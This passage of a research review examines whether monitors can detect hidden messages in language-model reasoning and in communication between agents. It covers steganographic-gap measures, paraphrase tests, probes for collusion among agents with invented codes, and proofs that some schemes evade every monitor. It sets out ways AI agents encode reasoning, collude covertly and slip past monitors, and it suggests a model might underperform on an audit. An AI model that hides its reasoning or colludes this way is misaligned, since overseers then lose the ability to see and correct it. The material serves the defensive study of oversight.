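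Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues (2020), in *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis*, compared two remedies. A developer can train one detector on many sources, or first identify each picture's source and then use a detector trained for it. *Facing the Cover Source Mismatch on JPHide* (2018) reports that, for the hiding program JPHide, identifying how a picture had been processed worked better than training on a mixture, and could work nearly as well as using a detector trained on the right source from the start. The processing could still be identified in pictures that contained hidden messages.

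When an operator replaces one language model with another, the monitor's source of text changes. The innocent text will differ as well as any hidden messages, so the operator may have to reset the monitor's threshold. But the operator usually knows which model wrote a text, so choosing the right detector should be easier than it is for pictures from unknown cameras.

Mismatch can also make the results of a leave-one-family-out test hard to interpret. Researchers often take a new scheme from someone else's work, along with its cover texts. If recall then falls from, say, 90 to 40 per cent, either the scheme or the covers could be responsible. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing the monitor on the new scheme in familiar covers and on a familiar scheme in the new covers.

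### What a detector gains from examples

A calculation shows the trade-off in each approach. Suppose a monitor can measure 100 independent features of a text, each following a bell curve in innocent text, and each scheme raises or lowers one feature by three standard deviations. All the monitors in the table have a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| What the monitor watches | Recall on schemes like its examples | Recall on other schemes |
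|---|---|---|
| One feature, learned from one scheme | 75% | 1% |
| Eight features, learned from eight schemes | 50% | 1% |
| All 100 features, learned from innocent text | 19% | 19% |

The first monitor can flag any text in which its one feature is more than 2.3 standard deviations from normal in the known direction. The third has a hundred chances to raise a false alarm and must check for deviations in both directions, so its threshold is 3.9. The higher threshold makes it much weaker on known schemes, but it can catch some schemes it was never shown. Running the second and third monitors together, each with half the permitted false alarms, would catch about 42 per cent of messages from the eight known schemes and 15 per cent of messages from the others.

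Many real schemes change several features at once, and two schemes may change the same feature, in which case training a monitor on one helps it catch the other. Leave-one-family-out testing measures how much the families overlap in this way.

Bauer and colleagues compared detectors that had different amounts of information. They tested them on 1,000 ordinary Mastodon posts and 1,000 posts from the fine-tuned GPT-2 that contained hidden messages.

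| Detector | What it learned from | AUC | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class classifier | 10,000 ordinary posts | 0.529 | 0.10% |
| GLTR, a tool for spotting GPT-2 text | No posts; it uses the original GPT-2's word rankings | 0.535 | 0.13% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuning unknown | 10,000 ordinary posts and 10,000 encoded posts from the original GPT-2 | 0.706 | 7.4% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuning known | 10,000 ordinary posts and 10,000 encoded posts from the fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.795 | 22.1% |

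At the strict threshold, the one-class classifier, which was trained only on ordinary posts, flagged encoded posts no more often than innocent ones. But comparing it with RoBERTa overstates the value of training on examples, because the detectors also differ in quality. RoBERTa is a language model that OpenAI had adapted to recognise GPT-2's writing. The one-class classifier used only the average of each post's word vectors (lists of numbers representing the words' meanings), which discards word order. A stronger detector trained on the same ordinary posts might have done better. The recall figures are also rough, since a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent means one innocent post out of 1,000.

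The one-class classifier did much better, with an AUC of 0.760, when the encoded posts came from GPT-2 without fine-tuning. The hiding method was the same, but the posts were less like ordinary Mastodon news. The classifier was therefore probably detecting unfamiliar writing, and might also have flagged GPT-2 posts that carried no payload. The experiment also doesn't show whether knowledge of one scheme family helps a monitor catch another, because all the encoded posts came from the same family.

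Training on innocent text can still help a detector. Yi and colleagues trained a small language model on 10,000 innocent film reviews and no hidden messages. It gave clearly different perplexities to innocent and encoded sentences, while an untrained model showed no visible difference. They then trained detectors on innocent text first and labelled examples second. In one test on film reviews, adding the first stage raised accuracy from 95.4 to 96.3 per cent. Using about three times as much innocent text raised one detector's average accuracy from 94.7 to 95.4 per cent. The detectors had seen examples of the schemes in these tests, so the gains do not show whether the first stage would help with an unseen family.

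### Monitors of AI reasoning on unfamiliar ground

The monitor in Schulz and colleagues' experiments was a language model that received no examples or descriptions of the schemes, so every family was new to it, apart from anything it had learned in pretraining. It caught the schemes that a reader would find strange, such as codewords, but missed most of the formatting schemes. A mean over all the schemes would have hidden this difference.

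Tests that do not involve hidden messages provide broader evidence. In *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues gave monitors of AI reasoning five tasks: predicting when a model was about to stop reasoning, detecting self-destructive behaviour, estimating the model's uncertainty about its answer, recognising answers that simply agreed with the user, and flagging atypical answers. Methods trained on data for a particular task could do well, but standard language-model monitors and other off-the-shelf methods generalised poorly.

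Ivanova and colleagues tested changes in subject matter in an expanded version with nine tasks. One task was to tell whether a model had reached an answer independently or had deferred to a "Stanford professor" mentioned in the prompt. Another was to recognise deference to the user's opinion, first in moral dilemmas and then in judgements of whether a comment was sarcastic. The scores in the table are adjusted versions of recall multiplied by the true-negative rate, and random guessing scores 0.25.

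| Task and method | Familiar subject | New subject |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint: language-model monitor without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Professor's hint: classifier based on word frequencies | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Professor's hint: attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| User's opinion: language-model monitor with a few examples | 0.825 | About chance |
| User's opinion: linear probe | 0.809 | About chance |

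A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of its text. The attention probe still performed well when the subject changed in the first task, but access to activations did not help the linear probe in the second.

Much of the loss in the second task seems to have come from the thresholds, which Ivanova and colleagues tuned on the familiar subject and then froze. AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less. An operator could recover some of this loss by setting a new threshold on innocent texts from the new setting, but that would help less if the monitor ranks the texts poorly. When GPT-5.2 had to predict whether a model would soon stop reasoning about a maths puzzle, its AUC was only 0.60 to 0.62, even with thresholds or examples taken from similar puzzles. With thresholds or examples from other subjects, it answered yes at least 93 per cent of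 the time, although the right answer was yes in only half the cases. Probes trained on those other subjects reached an AUC above 0.90 on the same puzzles.

Good results on a new subject need checking too. In the task about the user's opinion, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer had an AUC of 0.83 on the new subject, so a monitor could generalise by detecting uncertainty, without detecting deference at all. In a test with hidden messages, a monitor could similarly rely on length if every family made the texts longer. Ivanova and colleagues controlled for length in their task about when reasoning would end by balancing the two kinds of example within narrow length ranges.

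*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a later paper by the same group, reports that no method was best on all nine tasks. Narrow classifiers, language-model monitors and an AI agent with interpretability tools each did best on some of them, so specialised training was not always better. Human reviewers and carefully prompted monitors often did no better than chance. Results on familiar data often reflected shortcuts specific to one dataset.

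These studies changed the subject of the reasoning but kept the behaviour the same. A new scheme family changes what the monitor has to find, which may be a bigger change, so there is little reason to expect a monitor that fails on new subjects to succeed on new families. For misbehaviour in general, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) concludes that researchers can't yet reliably predict which kinds a monitor of AI reasoning will catch. It cites highly reliable detection of cheating on coding tasks but mixed results on deliberate underperformance.

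## Can hidden content be detected without knowing the scheme?

A monitor that checks a text for signs of a hidden message can miss a scheme whose signs it doesn't recognize. Anwar and colleagues propose measuring what the text enables a reader to do. A sender usually hides a message so that the receiver can act on it, so the receiver should do better with the text than an equally able reader who doesn't know the scheme. An auditor can look for that difference without decoding the message.

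Researchers can then use hand-built messages to check that a measure stays at zero when nothing is hidden and rises as they hide more. This check is useful even if no future system would use those schemes, just as a laboratory can check its scales with known weights that don't resemble what it will weigh later.

### One text, two readers

Suppose a model has to work out whether a coin shows heads or tails after a series of flips. It writes its working in private codewords, Sun for heads and Moon for tails, and then answers. An auditor gives this working to two readers. The receiver is the model itself, which knows the codewords. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know them. Both have to answer without any reasoning of their own, so they depend on the working.

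Each reader also answers without seeing the working. The improvement that comes from seeing it is the text's usable information for that reader:

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

U is the best average score the reader can achieve on the chosen task, measured here as the share of correct answers. A text can contain everything needed for the right answer and still have no usable information for a particular reader, such as an explanation in French for someone who reads only English.

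The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap:

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

In one of Anwar and colleagues' tests, the working raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the sentinel's by 37, a gap of 15 points. Dividing that gap by the receiver's 52-point gain gives a normalised gap of about 0.29, which means that the sentinel missed about 29 per cent of the help that the receiver got from the working. A normalised gap of 0 means that the working helps both readers equally, and 1 means that it helps only the receiver.

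The gap can be large even when a message is perfectly hidden in Cachin's sense. Suppose the prisoner opens three letters out of four with "Hi" and the rest with "Hello", while ordinary correspondents use each greeting half the time. The task is to say whether a letter hides something, and half of the letters do. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. The receiver knows the answer and gains 50 points. The sentinel does best by answering yes for "Hi" and no for "Hello", which is right 62.5 per cent of the time, a gain of 12.5 points. The normalised gap is 0.75. If the prisoner copies the ordinary frequencies exactly, which hides the message perfectly, the sentinel gains nothing and the gap rises to 1.

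Better hiding therefore widens the gap, while making the job harder for a monitor that sees only the text. The drawback is that the auditor has to run a reader that can decode the messages.

### Checking the measure on known messages

Anwar and colleagues first ran a deliberately artificial test. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, wrote out solutions to school maths problems, exam questions and coin-flip puzzles. The receiver saw the original solutions, and the sentinel saw copies in which a program had encoded a share of the words in ROT-13. When the same model served as both receiver and sentinel, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words encoded to 1 with all of them encoded, tracking the amount of encoding as it should. But the receiver never had to decode anything, so this test is weak evidence about models that encode their own reasoning.

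The gap was negative when a smaller model was the sentinel and few words were encoded. The smaller model was worse at solving the problems alone, so reading a solution could help it more.

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three versions of a model on the coin-flip task. The first reasoned in plain language, the second used Sun and Moon, and the third also used East for heads and West for tails.

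| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Moon, East, West | None | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | None | 0.70 |
| Sun, Moon, East, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

The number of unknown codewords doesn't determine the gap. A sentinel that lacked Sun and Moon had a gap of 0.70, while one that lacked only East and West had a gap of 0.29. The second sentinel could already follow part of the working, and it may have guessed the other two words from their context.

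The gap also shrank when Anwar and colleagues let the sentinel reason about the Sun and Moon texts before answering. The longer it could reason, the more often it decoded the codewords. An auditor who gives the sentinel too little time to reason will therefore overestimate how much is hidden.

Anwar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a substitution cipher. The model wrote programs containing a secret trigger, and the readers had to find the trigger from the model's encoded notes. The gap grew with the number of training examples, whichever sentinel they used. It was smaller with sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than with those based on GPT-5, so a newer model is not automatically a better sentinel. They suggest that GPT-4.1 may share habits with its fine-tuned copy, or that stricter safeguards may have limited GPT-5.

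A code that everyone can read should produce no gap. One test of this used a version of the loan experiment that Karpov described as dog-whistling, in which a model summarises a loan application and then decides on the basis of its summary. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh one accepted, and the model learned to write more negative summaries for the English. Given these summaries, the trained model and the untrained original each predicted the decision correctly 88 per cent of the time. The summaries raised the original's accuracy by about 22 points and the trained model's by only 11, so the normalised gap was −1.

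The summaries don't count as steganographic under this definition either, but they are still discriminatory, and an operator who wants to detect discrimination needs a different test. In Farquhar and colleagues' original version of the experiment, much longer training moved the model from this open code to a private one that did produce a gap.

### What the measure needs

The auditor has to be able to intercept the text, replay it to both readers, and observe their responses in a setting where harmful ones have no consequences. The text also has to affect the readers' answers during the test. If a receiver stores an instruction and acts on it a month later, the test will find no gap.

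A model's written reasoning usually meets all three conditions. Messages between agents from different companies may not, because an auditor who can copy the messages may be unable to run the other company's agent as the receiver.

The result also depends on the task. ROT-13 doesn't change digits, so Anwar and colleagues spelled out the mathematics in words for their first test. When they left the digits in and asked for the answers to the problems, the gap stayed near zero even for heavily encoded text, because the digits were enough to work out the answers. The gap rose sharply when they used the same encoding but asked whether the notes contained remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode". An auditor who had tried only the problems with digits would have found no sign of hidden content.

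Adding tasks helps, but Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of tasks, a message can exist that shows no gap on any listed task and a positive gap on some other task. They also prove that a gap can vanish because the auditor left out a fact that the receiver will have later. Suppose the hidden message is "do the opposite of the notice on the door". A receiver who hasn't seen the notice learns nothing from the message about what to do, so a test without the notice finds no gap.

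A positive gap doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide anything, because the sentinel may be less capable than the receiver or unfamiliar with harmless shorthand. Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence. They also suggest using people as the sentinel if the aim is reasoning that people can follow.

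A model that recognises the test could answer badly on purpose to hide its advantage. Anwar and colleagues reply that ignoring the text entirely would be conspicuous, so the model would have to do about as well as the sentinel without knowing which sentinel the auditor was using. This argument is plausible but untested.

The gap is also poorly suited to finding occasional covert messages, because it is an average over many texts. Averaging is needed because each reader gives only one answer per text, and either answer may be right by luck. If two readers answer questions about 1,000 texts and each is right about 70 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points. If one text in a hundred hides something that raises the receiver's accuracy on that text by 30 points, the average gap is only 0.3 points, which is too small to notice. The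 measure can still show that a model routinely encodes its reasoning.

### One reader, two versions of the text

An older approach rewords the text and gives it back to the same model. If the model hides useful content in its choice of words, rewording should destroy that content and make the model less accurate. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, paraphrased the first part of a model's reasoning and let the model finish the rest. This would have interrupted any encoded message partway, which should have made it harder for the model to continue. Instead, on most tasks, the more of the reasoning they paraphrased, the more often the model reached its original answer. They concluded that encoded reasoning, if there was any, did not contribute much to the model's accuracy.

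Interrupting a model like this can hurt its performance even if it hides nothing, because the paraphrased notes look unfamiliar. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, avoided the problem with a paraphrase-and-distil test, which trains new models on the notes:

1. Collect 10,000 correct solutions to maths problems, with their reasoning, from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
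2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase the reasoning.
3. Take the base model, which has not had the training that taught Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reason at length, and fine-tune one copy on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two copies.

If the wording had carried much hidden reasoning, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. It did about as well as the original reasoning model, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy doesn't seem to have depended on hidden content that paraphrasing removes. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no other leading developer had published an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning. They say Anthropic used the same kind of test for Claude Opus 4.6 and described it in the model's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on its safety tests).

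They object that each possible result has an innocent and a worrying explanation. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no encoding, or the paraphrases may have preserved it. The base model might also have failed to learn the code from either set of notes, but this is hard to reconcile with Roger's result, because both copies would then have done worse than the original model.

If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed hidden content, but it may also have dropped an ordinary reasoning step or made the notes harder to learn from. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a way to make reasoning harder to learn from on purpose, to stop people from training models on somebody else's reasoning. A program moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that support it. People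 can still follow the argument, but a model trained on this order has to state each conclusion before working it out. A paraphraser that happened to reorder notes this way could lower accuracy without removing any hidden messages.

### Six planted codes

To test how often paraphrasing removes a code, Anwar and colleagues again used loan applications. They trained a model to encode the applicant's nationality in its summaries in one of six ways, and to infer the loan decision from those summaries. Because nationality determined the decision, a reader who didn't know the applicant's nationality could be right only about 70 per cent of the time.

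They tried a light paraphraser, with instructions adapted from Roger's, and a heavy one, with instructions to disrupt any possible hidden channel while keeping the meaning. The trained model was right every time before paraphrasing. The table gives its accuracy after paraphrasing and the steganographic gap on the original summaries.

| What carried the code | Accuracy after light paraphrase | Accuracy after heavy paraphrase | Gap on original summaries |
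|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The light paraphraser removed only the code hidden in the choice between active and passive sentences. The heavy one damaged all four codes hidden in layout and wording, but it hardly affected the two hidden in meaning, because paraphrasing preserves meaning.

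Heavy paraphrasing also damaged the summaries. In a sample, 16 per cent lost or changed important information. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. A model trained on such text might do worse because of these errors alone.

Roger had thought it very unlikely that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would recognise and keep an encoding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had developed. The table weakens that argument, because a paraphraser can preserve a code without recognising it by leaving the headings unchanged. Still, the experiment tested only the paraphrasing step. Anwar and colleagues measured whether a model that already knew the code could still read it in the paraphrases, but did not test whether new models trained on the paraphrases would learn it. They acknowledge that codes planted by fine-tuning may be tidier than ones a model develops itself, and that maths has fewer places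 to hide a message than loan summaries do.

The gap was positive for all six codes, but the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had a receiver that could decode the messages and chose the task that the codes served. Unfamiliar style also inflated the largest gap. The summaries with coded headings were long and hedged, unlike the ones the sentinel had learned from, and the sentinel was right only 48 per cent of the time. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65 per cent, which cuts the gap from 52 points to about 35. An unfamiliar style can therefore produce a gap by itself. Auditors can guard against this by also measuring the gap on matched controls.

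### Card counting in code

A third approach looks inside the models. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), a study led from Oxford, Rose, Cullen and colleagues had four AI agents play blackjack. In half the sessions, two of them colluded. One tracked the cards already dealt, which indicates when the remaining cards favour the players, and had to pass this information in ordinary table talk to a partner, who adjusted its bets. In examples from Clubic, an enthusiastic remark about the dealer's luck meant "bet 250 dollars" and a complaint about the weather meant "bet nothing".

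The researchers told the agents to collude, but the agents invented the codes. The agents agreed on a new code in a private channel before each of 20 sessions, then used it for eight hands. A monitor that worked out one code could not use it in the next session.

Language models that read the table talk without any examples failed to distinguish these sessions from 20 innocent ones. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding sessions even after seeing examples of collusion in a different setting. Rose and colleagues indicate that strong models needed a few examples of this type of code to tell the sessions apart.

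They then trained probes (activation-based classifiers) on 50 committee discussions in which two of four agents had secret instructions to steer a vote, along with innocent versions of the same discussions. A probe scores each agent on how much its activations resemble a colluder's. The researchers combined these scores across the group. One method subtracts the mean of the two lowest scores from the mean of the two highest. Scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0 give 1.9, which suggests that two agents differ from the others, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give only 0.2. Another method measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the probe's scores.

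Rose and colleagues tested five methods on four open models. The best method for each model had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack sessions, although the training data contained none. An operator who had to choose a method in advance might do worse, because the best one varied with the model and the task. With Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity method separated the sessions perfectly, but only 20 of them were innocent, and zero false alarms in 20 sessions is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 14 per cent. On six other kinds of collusion, such as sabotaged code reviews, the best method with that model had a recall of only 38 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

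A simpler clue is whether the partner's bets follow the card count, which the researchers checked to confirm that the collusion had worked. A casino that can see the cards and the bets could check this too without decoding the messages, but an agent that counted the cards itself would produce the same pattern.

### Did the probes detect the messages?

In these sessions, only the colluders had instructions to collude, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions, even if it detected nothing about the coded remarks. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this in committee discussions and code reviews, rather than blackjack, with agents that were instructed to collude but refused.

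| Probe and comparison | AUC |
|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' kind of probe: colluders against refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe trained with refusers as innocent examples: colluders against refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe, with the instruction removed from what the agents read | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices after identical instructions, with the instruction removed | 0.73 |

The first probe did no better than guessing. The second seemed perfect, but it relied mostly on a note in the refusers' prompts saying that they had decided not to take part. Removing the instructions also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the drop to 0.61. The 0.73 is better evidence that activations reflect an agent's decision, since agents that joined and those that refused had read the same prompt. But as a monitor, that probe caught only 45 per cent of attempts at a false-positive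 rate of 1 per cent.

Rose and colleagues found a similar weakness when nobody had told the agents to collude. In an experiment based on earlier research, two agents had to check each other's work, but a fault kept them from sending enough of it to check properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The agents openly stated what they were doing in only two of those rounds. Three of the five detection methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73. The researchers could not tell whether the agents had colluded or just judged badly, so the labels are uncertain.

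The near-perfect blackjack result therefore shows that activations can reveal that agents are colluding, or at least that they have been told to collude. It is still unknown whether activations also reveal the hidden message.

Cross-agent detection also requires the activations of every agent. A company can record these if it runs all the agents on its own computers, but when its agents deal with a competitor's agents, it normally sees only the competitor's messages, not their activations. Westphal and colleagues found that training can teach a model to defeat such detectors.

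Anyone who can record an agent's activations can usually read its instructions and private messages too. In the blackjack experiment, reading the private channel would have exposed the plan before the first hand. Probes are more useful when no instruction or message reveals the plan. Mohsin and Rahman tested such a case by training the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. Probes trained only on agents with written instructions detected these agents with an AUC of 0.995, though the probes may have been responding to some other trace of the training.

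## Do results on known schemes say anything about schemes no one has designed?

Good results on known schemes cannot show that a monitor will catch every unknown one, because some schemes leave no detectable trace in the text. The results may still be some evidence of how well the monitor would catch unknown schemes that do leave a trace.

### A limit on every monitor

The limit follows from Cachin's definition. Suppose a monitor never raises a false alarm, and let β be the share of messages with a payload that it misses. The monitor turns each text into a verdict, "flag" or "pass". Innocent texts pass with probability 1 and texts with a payload pass with probability β, so the divergence between the two sets of verdicts is

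1 · log₂(1/β)

The "flag" verdict adds nothing, because innocent texts never receive it. A verdict can't contain more evidence than the text behind it, so this divergence can't exceed ε, the limit on the divergence between the texts themselves. That gives

β ≥ 2^(−ε)

If ε is 0.1 bits, roughly the Huffman code's divergence per token in the earlier example with three tokens, the monitor misses at least 93 per cent of one-token texts. Divergence adds up over independent tokens, so a 100-token text has an ε of 10 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls below 0.1 per cent. If the divergence is zero for each token, it stays zero however long the text is, and the monitor misses every text.

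A minimum of 0.1 per cent allows good detection but doesn't guarantee it. In the Huffman example, the model could have written any of the sender's texts innocently, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm misses all of them, however long they are. In 100 tokens, the rarest token should appear about 10 times, but the sender uses it about 25 times. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, a monitor that flags texts with 18 or more uses of that token would catch 96 per cent of the messages. But the monitor would need the model's probabilities and would have to check that token. If it measured sentence length instead, it would probably catch almost nothing.

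Cachin's limit applies even to a warden with unlimited computing power. In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn considered a warden with realistic computing power. He can collect as many innocent messages as he likes. He then queries a source that either hides payloads he chooses or ignores them and sends ordinary messages, and he has to work out which. His advantage is the difference between his probabilities of answering "hidden" in the two cases.

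They proved that if one-way functions exist, there is a scheme for which every efficient warden's advantage is negligible. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. A monitor that reliably caught this scheme would therefore also break cryptography that experts believe is secure.

The proof assumes that the sender and receiver share a key, that no possible next block of the message has a probability of one half or more, and that the sender can sample perfectly from the distribution of ordinary messages, returning to the same point as often as necessary. Hopper and colleagues call the last assumption the weakest point of their constructions, because a person can't write many independent versions of the same letter, and a real warden would exploit that. This assumption is less of a problem for a language model,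 which can continue the same opening repeatedly.

The journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford) adds that secure steganography is impossible without one-way functions. *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) disputes this. The disagreement makes little difference to a monitor, since the original proof requires only that one-way functions be sufficient for secure steganography.

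In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents with ordinary software tools can use published undetectable schemes, and that the agents mostly choose schemes from broad, known families. No developer can therefore claim that a monitor that reads only text covers every scheme, whatever its test scores.

### What every hidden channel needs

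Unknown schemes have to meet some of the same conditions as known ones, which is the main reason to expect test results to carry over.

A sender can hide information only where it has a free choice. If an AI agent can answer only "approve" or "reject", and the facts determine which, its answer can't carry any extra information. If it can also give any one of eight equally suitable reasons, its choice of reason can carry three bits, whatever the scheme. An operator can list the free choices in a channel and remove some of them without knowing how a sender would use them. Testing a monitor on hand-built messages that use each remaining choice then gives some evidence about unknown schemes, because those schemes would have to use the same choices.

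The receiver must also be able to decode the message, so the two parties need either a pattern that the receiver can find without help or a shared key. A monitor may notice the pattern, and an operator may notice the parties agreeing on the key.

Finally, the message normally has to affect what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues rely on this condition when they measure the steganographic gap.

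The behaviour of current models also gives some evidence that results on known schemes apply to new ones. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide messages in pictures without suggesting a method, it mostly used a few recognisable kinds of code, and the tool-using agents also kept to known families. This is unsurprising, because models learn about hiding messages from what people have written and so start with methods people have described.

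But in those experiments, somebody had asked the models to hide a message. A model that gradually develops a private code because training rewards the result has received no such request, so it may never use its knowledge of steganography.

### Why known schemes may be a poor sample

Researchers test monitors on schemes that somebody thought of, managed to program and considered worth publishing. The earlier bound, under which a monitor that catches eight held-out families could still miss 31 per cent of families, assumed that new families come from the same source as the old ones. Schemes that no one has designed don't come from that source, so the bound doesn't cover them.

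More testing doesn't solve this. Suppose designers could think of 60 per cent of all workable families. A monitor that catches 59 of those families without a miss would, with 95 per cent confidence, miss no more than 5 per cent of the families designers could think of. It might still miss all the others, which would bring the total to

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 100% = 43%

And nobody knows whether the right figure is 60 per cent, 95 or 10.

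*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a reason to think that learned codes will be hard to foresee. Agents that learn to cooperate can usually settle on any of several conventions that work equally well. In a warehouse, for example, either "Noted" or "Understood" could come to mean that the left aisle is blocked. Accidents of training, such as random starting values and quirks in the data, determine which convention the agents adopt. An observer who can't rerun the training generally can't predict or reproduce the result.

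This argument is theoretical, and it matters less for some monitors than for others. A monitor can detect the signal "Noted" without having predicted it, by finding that this acknowledgement appears only when an aisle is blocked. To do that, it needs enough records of both the messages and the aisles for the pattern to be detectable.

Schroeder de Witt's other argument is that limiting how much a program can leak doesn't limit the harm if the program can choose what to leak. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how a customer could stop a program from leaking her data to its owner, for example by hiding it in the exact amount of a bill. He suggested reducing the capacity of any channel that the customer couldn't remove. An ordinary program would be no more likely to leak a damaging fact than a random fragment of the record, but a strategic agent with only one bit available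 could use it to reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

Tests with large payloads may therefore overstate how well monitors catch the messages that matter. At the strict threshold, Dimgba and Williams's monitor caught far fewer of the small synonym messages than of the larger rank messages, although payload size may not explain the whole difference.

Schroeder de Witt also questions how much it helps to watch what the receiver does, since this works only if the behaviour becomes visible in time to prevent the harm. If an agent receives one bit and makes one irreversible payment, an auditor may have nothing to compare until the money has gone.

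### A channel that nobody designed

In at least one well-documented case, text carried something that no person or model planned to put there. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through data unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to owls, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often.

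van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. Each student learned from 10,000 filtered answers, and a control student learned from answers by the same model without the preference. In the most striking case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of answers, and the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78 per cent.

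A simple classifier trained to tell the teacher's number sequences from the control sequences had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. That is useless for judging one sequence. If the difference is real, though, it equals about a tenth of a standard deviation in the classifier's scores, and averaging over 10,000 independent sequences would easily reveal it. But an auditor would need a large matched sample from the same model without the preference, and the comparison would show only that the two sources differed, not what a student would learn from them.

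More careful reading hasn't helped much. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) extended the effect from numbers to paraphrases of ordinary prose. It reports that strict checks of the paraphrases, a keyword search and a second judge all supported the conclusion that the meaning of the text wasn't carrying the preference. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 when the text contradicted it.

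Rewording is not a reliable remedy either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students still acquired the preference in many configurations after paraphrases replaced the prompts in the training data.

Looking inside a model as it reads the data gives mixed results. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the activations showed no evidence of the hidden preference. The gradients, which indicate how training on the data would change the model, partly revealed it in some data sets but revealed nothing when the teacher's preference came from its prompt.

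In one version of the effect, the student never sees any text by the other model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained students on their own outputs, each scored once by a judge with a hidden preference. Of 48 experimental designs, two failed a validity check, and in 17 the preference reached the student, including some in which the student wrote only numbers. Transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in scores between judges. A monitor searching the judge's writing for hidden content would have had only the scores to examine.

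These results have clear limits. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, one of their three models, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. Transfer between different kinds of model has been inconsistent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect in open models to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the model's opening instructions. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 per cent without them.

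Subliminal learning shows that a text can affect a model through features that people wouldn't think to check. The student model picks up a tendency by training on thousands of examples, not by reading an instruction, so the effect isn't evidence that two running agents could communicate this way.

The most successful detection method compares the text's effects on models trained on it, without examining the text itself. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) use one teacher model to generate several data sets, each for a different task, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each. Each copy's weights change slightly differently because its task teaches different skills, but the teacher's hidden preference should push all the copies in much the same direction.

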